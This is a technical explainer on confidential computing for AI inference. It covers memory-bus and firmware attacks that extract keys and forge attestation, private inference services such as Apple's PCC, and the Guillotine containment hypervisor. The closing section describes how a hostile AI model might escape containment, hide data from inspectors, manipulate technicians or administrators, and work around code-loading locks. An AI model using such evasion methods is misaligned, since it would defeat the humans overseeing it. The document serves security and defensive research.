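Anyone who taps the connection between the processor and its memory sees only ciphertext, the encrypted form of the VM's data. TEE.fail taps it with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and copies the traffic to a recording instrument.

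Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for monitoring a server's memory traffic at around $170,000. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They were the first to attack DDR5, the memory in current servers, this way. Their device can monitor only one of a server's memory channels, so the attacker also has to control the host's operating system and steer the data they want onto that channel, which a hostile operator can do.

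The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. Under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program in the hospital's VM writes each digit of the secret number 3132 in turn to the same memory address.

| Step | Digit written | Ciphertext with deterministic encryption | Ciphertext with fresh encryption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | C8 | C8 |
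| 2 | 1 | 4A | 91 |
| 3 | 3 | C8 | 0F |
| 4 | 2 | E5 | 6B |

The observer can't decrypt C8 but can see that the first and third digits are the same, and that the other two differ from them and from each other. Only 720 of the 10,000 possible four-digit numbers fit this pattern. If the observer has also watched the program write known digits to the same place, they can match each ciphertext to its digit and read the whole number. Fresh encryption, which mixes a new value into every write, would hide the repetition.

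A program that signs messages takes its secret key a few bits at a time and, for each group of bits, uses the matching entry from a small table. The program calculates this table from public values, so an attacker can learn which ciphertext belongs to which entry. Chuang and colleagues identified the entries the program used from their ciphertexts and recovered the key group by group. They needed to observe only one signature to obtain an Intel attestation key.

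TEE.fail also extracted signing keys from a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. The VM was using OpenSSL, a common encryption library, with code designed to take the same time whatever the key. This design prevents timing leaks but doesn't change what goes to memory. AMD had added a feature to Zen 5 that stops the host's software from reading a VM's ciphertext, but it can't stop a device on the memory connection from doing so.

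### A real GPU report for an unprotected machine

On each Intel server, a program signed by Intel holds the key used to authenticate all of the machine's attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from machines that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", meaning their security updates were current. Anyone with the key can sign a report about any software on any machine, including one with no protection. The extraction took about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review whose author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses this hardware. A forged report with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level.

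Suppose the hospital's operator has such a key and runs the hospital's model in an ordinary VM, whose memory it can read. When the hospital asks for evidence, the operator signs a false CPU report. The hospital also sends a random number for the GPU to sign. The operator forwards that number to a genuine H100 in another computer and sends back the H100's signed response. Both signatures are valid, so the hospital releases the keys to its data.

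Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running containers in Intel confidential VMs, by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any hardware protection.

The attack worked because nothing in the GPU's report identified the VM that was using the GPU (*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*). The random number shows that a genuine GPU has just responded, but not where that GPU is. Normally, the CPU's report makes up for this by showing that the VM software that contacts the GPU can be trusted. When that report is false, the software can pass along any GPU's response.

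A draft submitted to the IETF, which sets internet standards, proposes a joint report for Intel confidential VMs and their NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A customer would release keys only after checking that all the parts are cryptographically bound together. This should make it harder to borrow a GPU's report, but an operator with a stolen CPU key could still attach its own genuine H100 to an unprotected VM, forge a CPU report claiming that the VM was protected, and read the prompts there.

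Protecting only the attestation keys wouldn't be enough either. In another test, Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from the memory of a node in Secret Network, a blockchain service that runs on SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting a single program. They used it to get the master key that all the network's nodes share.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers disclosed two related attacks on 30 September 2025, a month before TEE.fail. Both worked on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory.

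WireTap came from the same researchers as TEE.fail and used the same passive method against SGX. It also cost about $1,000, and it extracted a key in less than 45 minutes.

Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and elsewhere, alters memory traffic as well as observing it. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so the server's checks find nothing wrong. It then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to The Hacker News (2025). Test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) puts the interposer's cost at under $50. The attack let the researchers read and write the memory of SGX programs and falsify attestation for AMD's confidential VMs.

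An attacker can use such a device without decrypting anything. Suppose the hospital's VM stores "access allowed" and later replaces it with "access denied" at the same address. The memory has no record of which version is newer, so if the attacker saved the old ciphertext and puts it back, the processor decrypts it correctly and the VM reads "access allowed".

These attacks still work on newer memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports a hardware attack, disclosed in September 2026, that silently discards data on its way to memory. The VM then continues with old data that should have been overwritten.

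### Fabricked: a protection table that stays empty

Fabricked also makes writes to memory disappear, but it needs no device on the memory connection. An AMD server processor consists of several small chips joined by a network called Infinity Fabric. The network's routing settings determine whether each request goes to memory or to a device such as a network card.

AMD's secure processor and the server's boot firmware both configure the routing. The secure processor is a small processor on the chip that runs only firmware signed by AMD. The motherboard's maker or the cloud provider supplies the boot firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted. Before the operating system starts, the boot firmware should send the secure processor a request to lock the settings.

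AMD's protection also relies on a table in main memory that lists who may use each 4 KB page. For example, an entry might assign page 900 to the hospital's VM and prevent the hypervisor from writing to it. The hardware checks the table when anything tries to use memory. When the host turns protection on, the secure processor fills in the table's initial entries, including those that stop the hypervisor from editing the table itself.

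In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed the boot firmware so that it never requested the lock. The secure processor didn't check whether the settings were locked. The researchers then changed the routing so that the secure processor's writes to the table went to addresses where no device responded. The writes were lost without an error, and the secure processor reported that protection had started successfully. The table still held the hypervisor's contents, so the hypervisor could keep editing it.

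The attack needed more than unlocked settings, because the researchers could change only the rules for device traffic, and the secure processor was writing to ordinary memory. It worked because the network applied the device rules to the secure processor's requests first. The researchers couldn't tell whether AMD intended this or it was a hardware bug.

Fabricked uses control of the table to forge attestation. The attacker starts an altered VM and, just before the VM requests its attestation report, replaces its stored measurement with one from the genuine software. The secure processor then signs the false report with its real key. Unlike TEE.fail, this attack doesn't require stealing a key.

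They also turned on a debugging feature that lets the host ask the secure processor to decrypt a VM's memory. The attestation report shows customers whether this feature is on, so the researchers turned it on after attestation. The setting is encrypted, but overwriting it with arbitrary data has a 50% chance of turning the feature on. Over 1,006 runs, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and the VM couldn't detect the failed attempts.

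The Fabricked paper reports a 100% success rate for forging attestation, but Tom's Hardware applies that figure to Fabricked as a whole. Each attempt at the debugging attack depends on chance, though an attacker can repeat it until it works.

### Which machines are affected, and AMD's fix

Schlüter and colleagues tested one server, with a 16-core Zen 5 processor. They had no suitable motherboard for older generations, and they didn't try the attack on rented cloud machines because providers restrict firmware changes and a mistake might have damaged the hardware. They therefore didn't show that any particular cloud was vulnerable, but a cloud provider controls its own boot firmware and could make the same change.

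AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) says the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, affects "some Zen 5-based products", but it also lists fixes for three older series of server processors, so their owners should update too. AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025 and released the main server fixes between 26 November and 15 December, about four months before the public announcement. The notice also lists the version numbers that appear in attestation reports once a machine has the fix, so the hospital can refuse to use machines without it.

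AMD rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10. The score is lower because an attacker needs administrator privileges and because AMD counted no loss of confidentiality. But the hospital bought this protection to guard against administrators, and the researchers showed that they could read a VM's memory. The hospital should therefore treat the flaw as more serious than AMD's rating.

Fabricked proposes that the secure processor check the lock, or set it itself, and then recheck where its important data is. It also proposes that the hardware route the secure processor's writes according to the memory rules, which might require a new generation of processors. AMD's notice describes the flaw as a missing check of the lock but doesn't explain the fix in detail.

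The same group has found another way to misuse this network. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) changed the addresses of devices inside the processor to make the secure processor write values of their choice to memory. Firmware updates can fix individual flaws of this kind, but they take time to reach servers. The Hacker News reports that AMD's fixes for two further flaws, Mior and Skyfall, were dated 12 August 2026, but that AMD planned to give server makers the full platform firmware only in November and December.

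It is unknown whether Intel's confidential VMs have a similar flaw. Intel also treats boot firmware as untrusted, but it keeps its checks secret, so Schlüter and colleagues couldn't test them. They cite a review in which Google looked for such weaknesses and found none, but complained about the lack of documentation and source code.

### The dispute over physical attacks

| | TEE.fail | Fabricked |
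| --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker needs | A device on the memory connection and control of the host's software | Control of the boot firmware and hypervisor |
| What fails | Encryption reveals when data repeats | The secure processor doesn't check that routing is locked |
| Within the vendors' threat model | No | Yes |
| Fix for existing machines | None for the encryption | Firmware update |
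| What a customer can check | The machine's location, if the operator offers proof | The firmware version in the attestation report |

Fabricked broke a security guarantee that AMD had made, and AMD fixed the flaw. TEE.fail used a kind of attack that the vendors had already excluded from their guarantees. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the research doesn't change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company doesn't plan any mitigations, for the same reason.

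Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use the technology to protect themselves from the data centre's operator, whom the vendors assume will keep attackers away from the hardware. They also reject the claim that such attacks need expensive laboratories, since a hobbyist could afford to carry out theirs. KU Leuven (2025) adds that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could access a server and carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace.

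The vendors are right that their documents excluded these attacks, but a buyer could easily miss the gap because several companies supply the protection. In its white paper, NVIDIA leaves defending against taps on the CPU's memory to the CPU's maker, and both CPU makers decline to cover them. So no vendor promises to protect the hospital's prompts in that memory against a $1,000 device.

AMD sometimes fixes flaws even when it considers the attack out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes firmware updates for a different attack that, like this one, requires physical access and falls outside AMD's threat model. But Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory.

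Some people who work on confidential computing think it should come with weaker promises. The Ritual employee's review quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google until 2025 and considers it a mistake to try to exclude the host from what customers must trust. She thinks confidential computing is useful because it makes handing over customers' data too expensive, and because a single whistleblower could ruin a cloud provider that stole from its customers.

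### What the remedies would cost

Fresh encryption would address the cause of TEE.fail. Integrity checks that also detect old data could let the processor catch the changes that Battering RAM makes. They would also have hindered Fabricked, which took over the table and then overwrote data that was encrypted but had no integrity check. These changes would also help protect secrets other than keys. Schlüter and colleagues cite two earlier attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used visible ciphertext to recover neural networks' weights and users' inputs.

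Intel has built memory protection like this before. SGX on PCs encrypted the same data differently each time it was written and guarded against tampering and replay, but it supported only 512 MB of protected memory. Intel gave up these features to support up to 1 TB on servers. To provide them, the processor needs a changing counter and a check value for each block of memory. It also has to protect the counters, or an attacker could restore old data along with its old counter. If the counter and check value each took 8 bytes per 64-byte block, 1 TB of protected memory would need another 256 GB. The processor would also have to read and check this extra data. Chuang and colleagues say that making this work at server scale needs more research. The hospital would then have to wait for new processors.

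Tying attestation to a known site could help sooner. This is most useful when the hospital buys from an AI company that claims to rent its machines from a large cloud provider. The hospital can't see whether the machine is in the provider's data centre or in the AI company's office with an interposer attached. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the CPU's report against a second report from a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that records what a machine loaded at start-up. The cloud provider certifies this component. The two reports must match on the software, which makes it hard to combine reports from different machines.

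The researchers tested the design on Intel servers in Google's cloud and reported minimal slowdown. They also proved, in a formal model, that it stops an operator from passing off another machine's evidence. The design doesn't yet work with AMD's confidential VMs, whose reports cover what a VM starts with but not what it loads later.

Google now offers a simpler check. Intel's attestation evidence includes a number that identifies the processor, and customers can look up that number in a registry Google publishes. Flashbots, a company that builds software for the Ethereum blockchain and employs several of the *Proof of Cloud* researchers, has added this check, which takes one web request, to its verification software. A key stolen from a server in someone's basement would fail the check because that server isn't in Google's registry. The check works only for Google's servers, but Intel has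 specified a similar endorsement that any hosting company could sign. According to the Ritual employee's review, the tools for it weren't yet available and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

Both methods require the customer to trust the cloud provider again. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. That argument is weaker if a government forces the provider to cooperate. According to the same review, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, each demanding records and requiring the recipient to keep the demand secret.

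Revoking a stolen attestation key is easy, but somebody first has to notice the theft. A forged report looks like a real one, and a hostile operator won't admit to stealing the key. An honest operator that suspects a theft can reset the server to give it a new identity. Under Intel's planned endorsements, the old identity would then stop working. But the new keys would still be in memory with the same weakness, so an attacker who returned with an interposer could steal them too.

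Physical security at the data centre, which a later section examines, makes that return visit harder. An attacker has to bring in the equipment, attach it to a server and collect the results, which at a large cloud provider would probably take several people. The hospital pays for the guards and access controls through its bill, but usually has to trust the provider that they work.

Smaller hosts may not be able to offer this protection, and some networks let anyone with the right processor join. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users of such networks list the processors they know to be in secure places and refuse to send secrets to any others. This removes the openness that attracted many users. According to the Ritual employee's review, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

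## Private inference services: Apple's Private Cloud Compute and comparable designs

Even if the vendors fixed all these flaws and no administrator could read the confidential VM that receives the hospital's prompts, the program inside the VM could still log every prompt and send the log to the operator. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the program has legitimate access to the text. A complete private service therefore also needs software that keeps no user data and gives staff no way to log in, user devices that send data only to approved servers, and a public record of the software those servers may run.

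Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a private inference service, in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Google and Meta run comparable services.

### Apple's five requirements

Apple protects iMessage with end-to-end encryption, so its servers can't read the messages. A server running an AI model can't use the same protection, because the model has to process readable text. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements for such a server.

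| Requirement | Meaning | Main mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request, then deletes it | No stored requests; disk keys change at each full restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, whatever staff policy says | Load balancers and other outside components never hold the decryption keys |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff can't bypass the protection, even during an outage | No remote login or debugger |
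| Non-targetability | An attacker can't single out one user without attacking the whole system | Hidden identities; only a few servers can read each request |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that it is what runs | Public log and published software |

The servers, which Apple calls nodes, run a cut-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. They have no general-purpose logging, so only measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a node. Each node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and nobody can approve more code while the node is running. An engineer fixing an outage therefore can't install a tool that happens to copy users' data.

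### How a request reaches a node without a name on it

Before an iPhone sends a request to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's load balancer gives it a set of nodes that are likely to be free. The phone checks each node's certificate and attestation, and encrypts the request so that only those nodes can decrypt it. The request goes through a relay run by another company, which has the phone's IP address but can't decrypt the request. Apple's load balancer receives only the information it needs to choose a suitable model, which doesn't include the address.

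The phone also has to prove, without revealing whose it is, that it is allowed to use the service. Apple uses RSA blind signatures for this. To illustrate with small numbers, suppose Apple signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and dividing by 33, which leaves the original number as the remainder.

The phone picks the token 5 and a secret number, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2<sup>3</sup> to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33, and asks Apple to sign 7. Apple returns 28. The phone divides this by its secret number to get 14, which is a valid signature for 5 because 14<sup>3</sup> is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. When the phone later presents 5 and 14, Apple can confirm the signature but hasn't seen either number before. It can't connect them to the 7, because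 a phone with the token 10 and the secret number 16 would also have sent 7.

Hiding the sender limits what an attacker gains by breaking into a node. If Apple had 10,000 nodes and the phone encrypted each request for 10 of them, one compromised node could decrypt about one request in 1,000, and the attacker couldn't choose whose. The attacker would have to control both the relay and the load balancer to steer requests to that node by the sender's internet address.

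Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but Apple includes an attacker who can reach a node and defeat some of its hardware protection. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, seals the server with a tamper switch and inspects it again at the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process. If an attacker still gets through, Apple relies on hiding users' identities to limit the damage.

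### A public record of approved software

Apple records measurements (cryptographic fingerprints) of all PCC software in a transparency log, a public list that anyone can check and nobody can shorten or rewrite without detection. A phone sends its data only to nodes whose attested measurements match a release in the log. To run a version that copied prompts, Apple would first have to add that version's measurements to the log.

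Apple may log a release's fingerprint well before it publishes the software, which it promises to do within 90 days of logging or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. The log makes it hard for Apple to hide what it ran, but phones may trust a release for up to three months before outside researchers can examine it and raise objections.

Researchers can run a slightly modified copy of a node on a Mac in Apple's Virtual Research Environment. They get the compiled software for every release, but source code for only some security-critical parts. According to SecurityWeek, the published source includes the code that validates nodes' attestations, the code that enforces the transparency log's rules on users' devices, and a filter that keeps private data out of the nodes' own logs. Apple pays $50,000 to $1 million for flaws that break PCC's guarantees. *Security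 research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the reward categories, which include attacks by people with physical or internal access.

Customers can't tell from published software whether staff followed the rules when preparing a server, so they have to rely on auditors. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) records that Ernst & Young examined the company's controls over the provisioning of PCC for the year to April 2026.

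### From Apple's servers to Google's

PCC first ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud (MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026)). The new servers have Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, and Google's Titan security chip. They handle the most demanding tasks, such as those where a model uses tools.

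This exposes PCC to the weaknesses of the hardware in the previous section. It also puts servers in a building controlled by Google, which Apple's users didn't previously have to consider. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several extra precautions. To guard against tampering in the supply chain, Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. For components that could leak users' data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone shouldn't be enough to forge an attestation. Neither precaution would stop someone from tapping the memory of a server that is in the ledger.

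Confidential computing usually excludes the host's software from the trusted computing base, but Apple includes it because hostile host software could exploit side channels. Apple applies the same transparency rules to this software as to the software inside the VM. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the host software for this purpose. This lets outsiders check more of the system, though it also gives them more code to read.

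Apple said in its announcement that it would phase in the protections over the summer preview, so early users didn't have all of them. It also promised an updated security guide and details of the research programme later in the year.

### Protecting the weights with a trusted loader

Apple's design mainly protects the user's data. An AI developer that rents its servers also needs to protect its model weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats protecting user data and protecting weights as separate aims. A service can achieve either without the other. For instance, if the operator decrypts a hospital's prompts and then passes them to a protected model, the weights stay secret from the operator but the prompts do not. A service advertised as "confidential inference" could therefore be protecting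 only the weights.

To protect the weights, the developer encrypts them before giving them to the operator. A small program called a loader runs in a trusted execution environment, where it decrypts the weights and runs the model. The loader gets the key in five steps:

1. The developer puts the key in a key management service, which releases it only to a loader the developer has approved.
2. The operator starts the loader and copies the encrypted weights into it.
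3. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its attestation report, which the hardware signs.
4. The key service checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back.
5. The loader decrypts the weights' key with its private key, then decrypts the weights.

The operator relays all these messages but can't use them. If it replaced the loader's public key with its own, the signature on the report would no longer match.

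The loader contains no secrets, so anyone can read its code. Because it works with many models, the developer can release a new model without asking everyone to review a new loader.

The key service is an easier target than the encryption. If the developer uses the cloud provider's key service, anyone who steals the developer's administrator account can change the release rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the hardware. The provider could also bypass the rules. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer then has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly. The developer can also run the service inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a model needs to load.

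The developer must also withdraw approval from old loaders. If a loader has a flaw, an attacker can start that version on genuine hardware and its attestation will be valid. The key service will then send the key to the flawed loader unless the developer has removed it from the approved list.

### Three owners who don't trust each other

Suppose the hospital owns the prompts, an AI developer owns the weights and a cloud company owns the machines. Each wants to know that the loader doesn't leak its secrets. Reading the source code isn't enough, because whoever compiles it could add code. The hospital can't be sure that a loader compiled by the developer doesn't copy prompts, and the developer can't be sure that one compiled by the cloud company doesn't copy the weights.

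Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces an identical program. All three parties compile the loader separately and compare the results. Every step, including packaging, has to be reproducible, and the parties still have to examine the compilers and any outside libraries.

Even with a public loader, the hospital can inspect only the program that runs the model, because the design keeps the model's architecture secret. As an earlier section described, some architectures let one user's text affect another's answer when both are in the same batch. A loader could pass every inspection and still run a model that leaks data this way. To prevent this, the hospital would need its own batches or a loader that blocks such architectures.

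Protecting the weights can also conflict with keeping prompts private. The developer wants to stop users from reconstructing the model from its answers. It could detect attempts by looking for suspicious patterns in users' questions, but the hospital doesn't want the developer to see its questions. The check could run inside the protected region and report only a yes or no, although the hospital would then have to inspect the check as well.

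Apple's original service avoided most of these disputes because Apple owned the model, the software and the servers, and only the data belonged to someone else.

### Google's and Meta's services

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. Like Apple, Google uses outside relays and anonymous tokens to hide who sent a request. The servers that receive and route requests run in confidential VMs on AMD processors. The models run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the TPU platform as hardened, with protection comparable to a trusted execution environment.

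The larger difference from Apple is that the phone relies on Google to check the server's attestation. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a public review of the system that NCC Group prepared for Google, describes the process. The phone encrypts its data with a public key that it already knows. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it only for a server with a valid token. Another Google service, Borg Prime, issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

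Anderson and colleagues say that Google itself could read users' data by having Borg Prime approve a modified server that sent copies elsewhere, and that only the hidden internet addresses would then protect a particular user. They consider this power unavoidable because Google designs the TPUs and could build a leak into the chip. Any company that makes its own hardware, including Apple, could do the same. But changing a chip is much harder than approving a modified server, and Apple's phones would refuse a server whose software wasn't in the public log.

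Google says users' data is unavailable to anyone else, "including Google". The review supports a narrower claim, that the system gives strong protection against a rogue employee. The reviewers spent 100 person-days and found no serious privacy flaw. They did find that, under certain conditions, an attacker might use timing to identify a user of the relay, but they rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users hides the signal. The review excluded the AMD platform, which Fabricked later broke.

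Google publishes fingerprints of its server programs before the programs handle traffic. In November 2025, it still listed letting outsiders inspect the attestation evidence as a future step.

Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI features in WhatsApp, uses a third party to keep its log of approved VM images, according to the online reference sysdesign-wiki. Having an outside party keep the log makes it harder for an operator to show one list to researchers and another to a targeted user.

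| Service | What attestation covers | Who can check | What the operator could still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private Cloud Compute | All code on the node; on Google Cloud, the host's software too | The user's device, against a public log; researchers, from the published software | Approve harmful software, but only by listing it publicly |
| Private AI Compute | Server software, from start-up to the operating system and programs | Google's own services; auditors Google invites; outsiders can see fingerprints | Approve a modified server internally |
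| Private Processing | VM images | Anyone who can compare an image with the third party's log | Approve a harmful image, leaving a record that Meta doesn't hold |

### Whether anyone reads the code

Attestation can't show that approved software is harmless. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) therefore argues that attestation alone would give users enough reason to trust a system only if they built all the software themselves, on hardware they could review. Almost nobody can do that, so users depend on strangers to examine the code.

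In 2026, one such examination found a serious flaw in PCC. Drinor Selmanaj of the security company Sentry used Apple's research environment to study darwin-init, the program that sets up a node when it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that darwin-init unpacks software archives with full administrator privileges, and that it didn't check the file names in one type of archive. The unpacking folder is four levels below "/var", so darwin-init would write a file named "../../../../db/settings" to "/var/db" instead of that folder.

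Two checks could have stopped this. In Apple's published source code, the function that should have validated the configuration was empty. Apple had also made checking each archive's hash optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could skip that check.

Selmanaj used the flaw to send some of the node's logs to his own server. The logs revealed each request's token count, timing and identifiers, but no prompts, according to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026). The same article reports that the altered node matched a clean one in every attestation field he could inspect. The attack had changed a settings file, and the attestation apparently covered only the code that read the file. He ran the test on a simulated node, so it isn't evidence that anyone attacked a real one.

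Apple says an attacker with a privileged position on the network might use the flaw to leak sensitive information (MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026)). People inside a data centre are the most likely to have that position, and PCC is supposed to protect users from them. Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3 and paid Selmanaj $150,000.

This case supports Apple's approach, because an outsider with no special access found the flaw and Apple fixed it. With an ordinary cloud service, he would have had no software to study. But phones had been accepting nodes with the flaw, even though the phones' checks worked as designed. The empty function was in published source code, which suggests that publication alone doesn't bring many careful readers.

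The log deters some abuse even when nobody is reading it, because a deliberate backdoor would remain on record and Apple can't know which releases researchers will examine later. It deters obvious spying more than subtle sabotage, because a missing check on file names looks the same whether a programmer forgot it or left it out on purpose.

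## When the AI workload is the adversary: the Guillotine proposal

Private Cloud Compute and similar services stop the operator from seeing what a workload is doing. An operator who distrusts the workload needs a boundary that keeps it in and lets the operator look inside. Mickens, Radway and Netravali, computer scientists from Harvard and Princeton, proposed a hypervisor for this purpose in *Guillotine* (2025), to contain AI models powerful enough to threaten humanity. Their design combines new processor hardware with a small hypervisor, switches that physically disconnect the machine, and laws that would require developers to use the system.

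### What encryption hides from the operator

Suppose the hospital gives its model tools to search patient records and run code, and puts the whole agent in a confidential VM on a rented host. If the agent starts sending records to a server outside the hospital, memory encryption won't stop it, just as it won't stop a program from logging prompts.

The operator can see where the traffic goes and how much there is. With an ordinary VM, the operator could also pause the machine, copy its memory and find out which records the agent had read and what programs it had written. With a confidential VM, that copy is ciphertext, and the host can't read the GPU's memory either. The operator can still cut the connection or turn the machine off, but has much less evidence for deciding whether to.

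Some monitoring needs access to a model's internal activity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect this activity at every token the model generates and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated reviewers. OpenAI can do this because it controls the software that runs its models. A company that only rents out the machine couldn't read that activity from a GPU in confidential mode.

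The hospital could run a monitor inside the encrypted region. It would then have to trust the monitor not to leak prompts, and would have to protect it from the agent, which might gain root privileges in the VM they share. GIFT-CC, described earlier, avoids the second problem by running its monitor in a separate confidential VM.

Guillotine gives up secrecy from the operator. Its hypervisor can read all of the model's memory and log its inputs, outputs and intermediate states for later review, so the hospital's prompts would end up in that log. Mickens and colleagues note that a 2024 report on protecting model weights, from the research organisation RAND, puts models inside confidential computing environments at its two strictest security levels, but they say the report addresses theft of the weights rather than containment of a malicious model. That is true, but a developer might need to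 prevent theft and contain the model on the same machine, and confidential computing would hide the memory that Guillotine's hypervisor needs to read.

### Separate cores and memory

The adversary in Guillotine's threat model is a fully trained model in use. Mickens and colleagues are especially worried that it could study its surroundings to learn how to escape, or rewrite itself to become more capable. They trust the hypervisor, the special hardware and the physical safeguards, but only partly trust the human administrators.

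An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as its virtual machines, so a program in a virtual machine may learn about the hypervisor through cache timing. Guillotine runs the model and the hypervisor on separate cores, with separate memory and caches. No wiring connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, so a mistake in a page table can't expose that memory to the model. Because the two sides share no cache, neither can observe the other through one.

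This removes many side channels, but probably not all. The model still sends requests to the hypervisor and could measure how long the replies take. The hypervisor's developers would have to make sure these delays reveal nothing useful.

In the other direction, a hypervisor core has almost unlimited access to a model core. It can pause the model core, read or change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, or turn it off. It can also erase everything left in the model core's caches and other internal parts, where a model might otherwise hide information during an inspection and recover it afterwards. This would be a covert channel in which the model is both sender and receiver.

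The hypervisor also locks the model cores' memory settings so that the model can't create new pages of executable code or change existing ones. Apple uses a similar lock to protect its operating systems, and Mickens and colleagues expect theirs to be cheap to build. They intend the lock to stop a model from improving itself by adding code while it runs, but it would also block conventional attacks that put new machine code into memory.

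An agent could get around this restriction without breaking the lock. For example, an approved Python interpreter reads programs as data, so an agent with access to it could write and run new programs without creating an executable page. A model's weights are also data. Mickens and colleagues mention protecting the pages that contain weights, but they explain the mechanism only for code. The lock also interferes with ordinary work, because an agent that writes and compiles software would have to run the results on another machine.

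### Every request goes through the hypervisor

A model core can't contact a disk, a network card or even a GPU directly. It writes a request into a region of memory that it shares with the hypervisor and signals a hypervisor core. The hypervisor examines the request and, if it looks reasonable, contacts the device and puts the result in the shared region. The hardware limits how often the model can signal, so the model can't overwhelm the hypervisor with requests.

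Mickens and colleagues call each permitted channel a port, and the hypervisor grants each port for one device. If the hospital's agent has a port for the records database but none for the network, it can read records but has no direct way to send them out. The rule also addresses attacks like GPUBreach, in which a tenant's own program on the GPU took over the host. The model could no longer send work to the GPU without the hypervisor seeing it first, but the hypervisor would still have to detect a hostile program.

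The hypervisor can be small because it doesn't share cores between customers or emulate devices for them. Mickens and colleagues want its developers to verify it formally, as others have done for seL4, and think the danger justifies the effort. If the hypervisor fails one of its internal checks, it takes the machine offline.

When the hypervisor connects to another computer, its certificate identifies it as running a potentially dangerous model. The hypervisor refuses connections from other Guillotine machines so that models can't work together to improve each other. Two models could still leave messages for each other on an ordinary server that both can use.

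Before anyone loads a model, a control terminal uses attestation to check that the hardware and hypervisor are genuine. Inspectors also have to look for unauthorized equipment, because a model might persuade a technician to install it.

### Six isolation levels and a legal requirement

The operator can respond to suspicious behaviour in steps.

| Level | What happens to the model |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | It can use all its ports |
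| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or logs more of what it does |
| Severed | It loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that investigators can examine its memory |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and the machine disconnects its network and power cables |
| Decapitation | As offline, but the machine damages the cables, so someone has to replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware |

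The hypervisor can move the model to a stricter level by itself but never to a looser one. Seven administrators control the system. At least five must agree to loosen the restrictions, while three can tighten them. If the model has deceived four of the seven, those four can't release it, and the other three can still shut it down. But three mistaken or dishonest administrators could also take away a service the hospital depends on, or even have the hardware destroyed.

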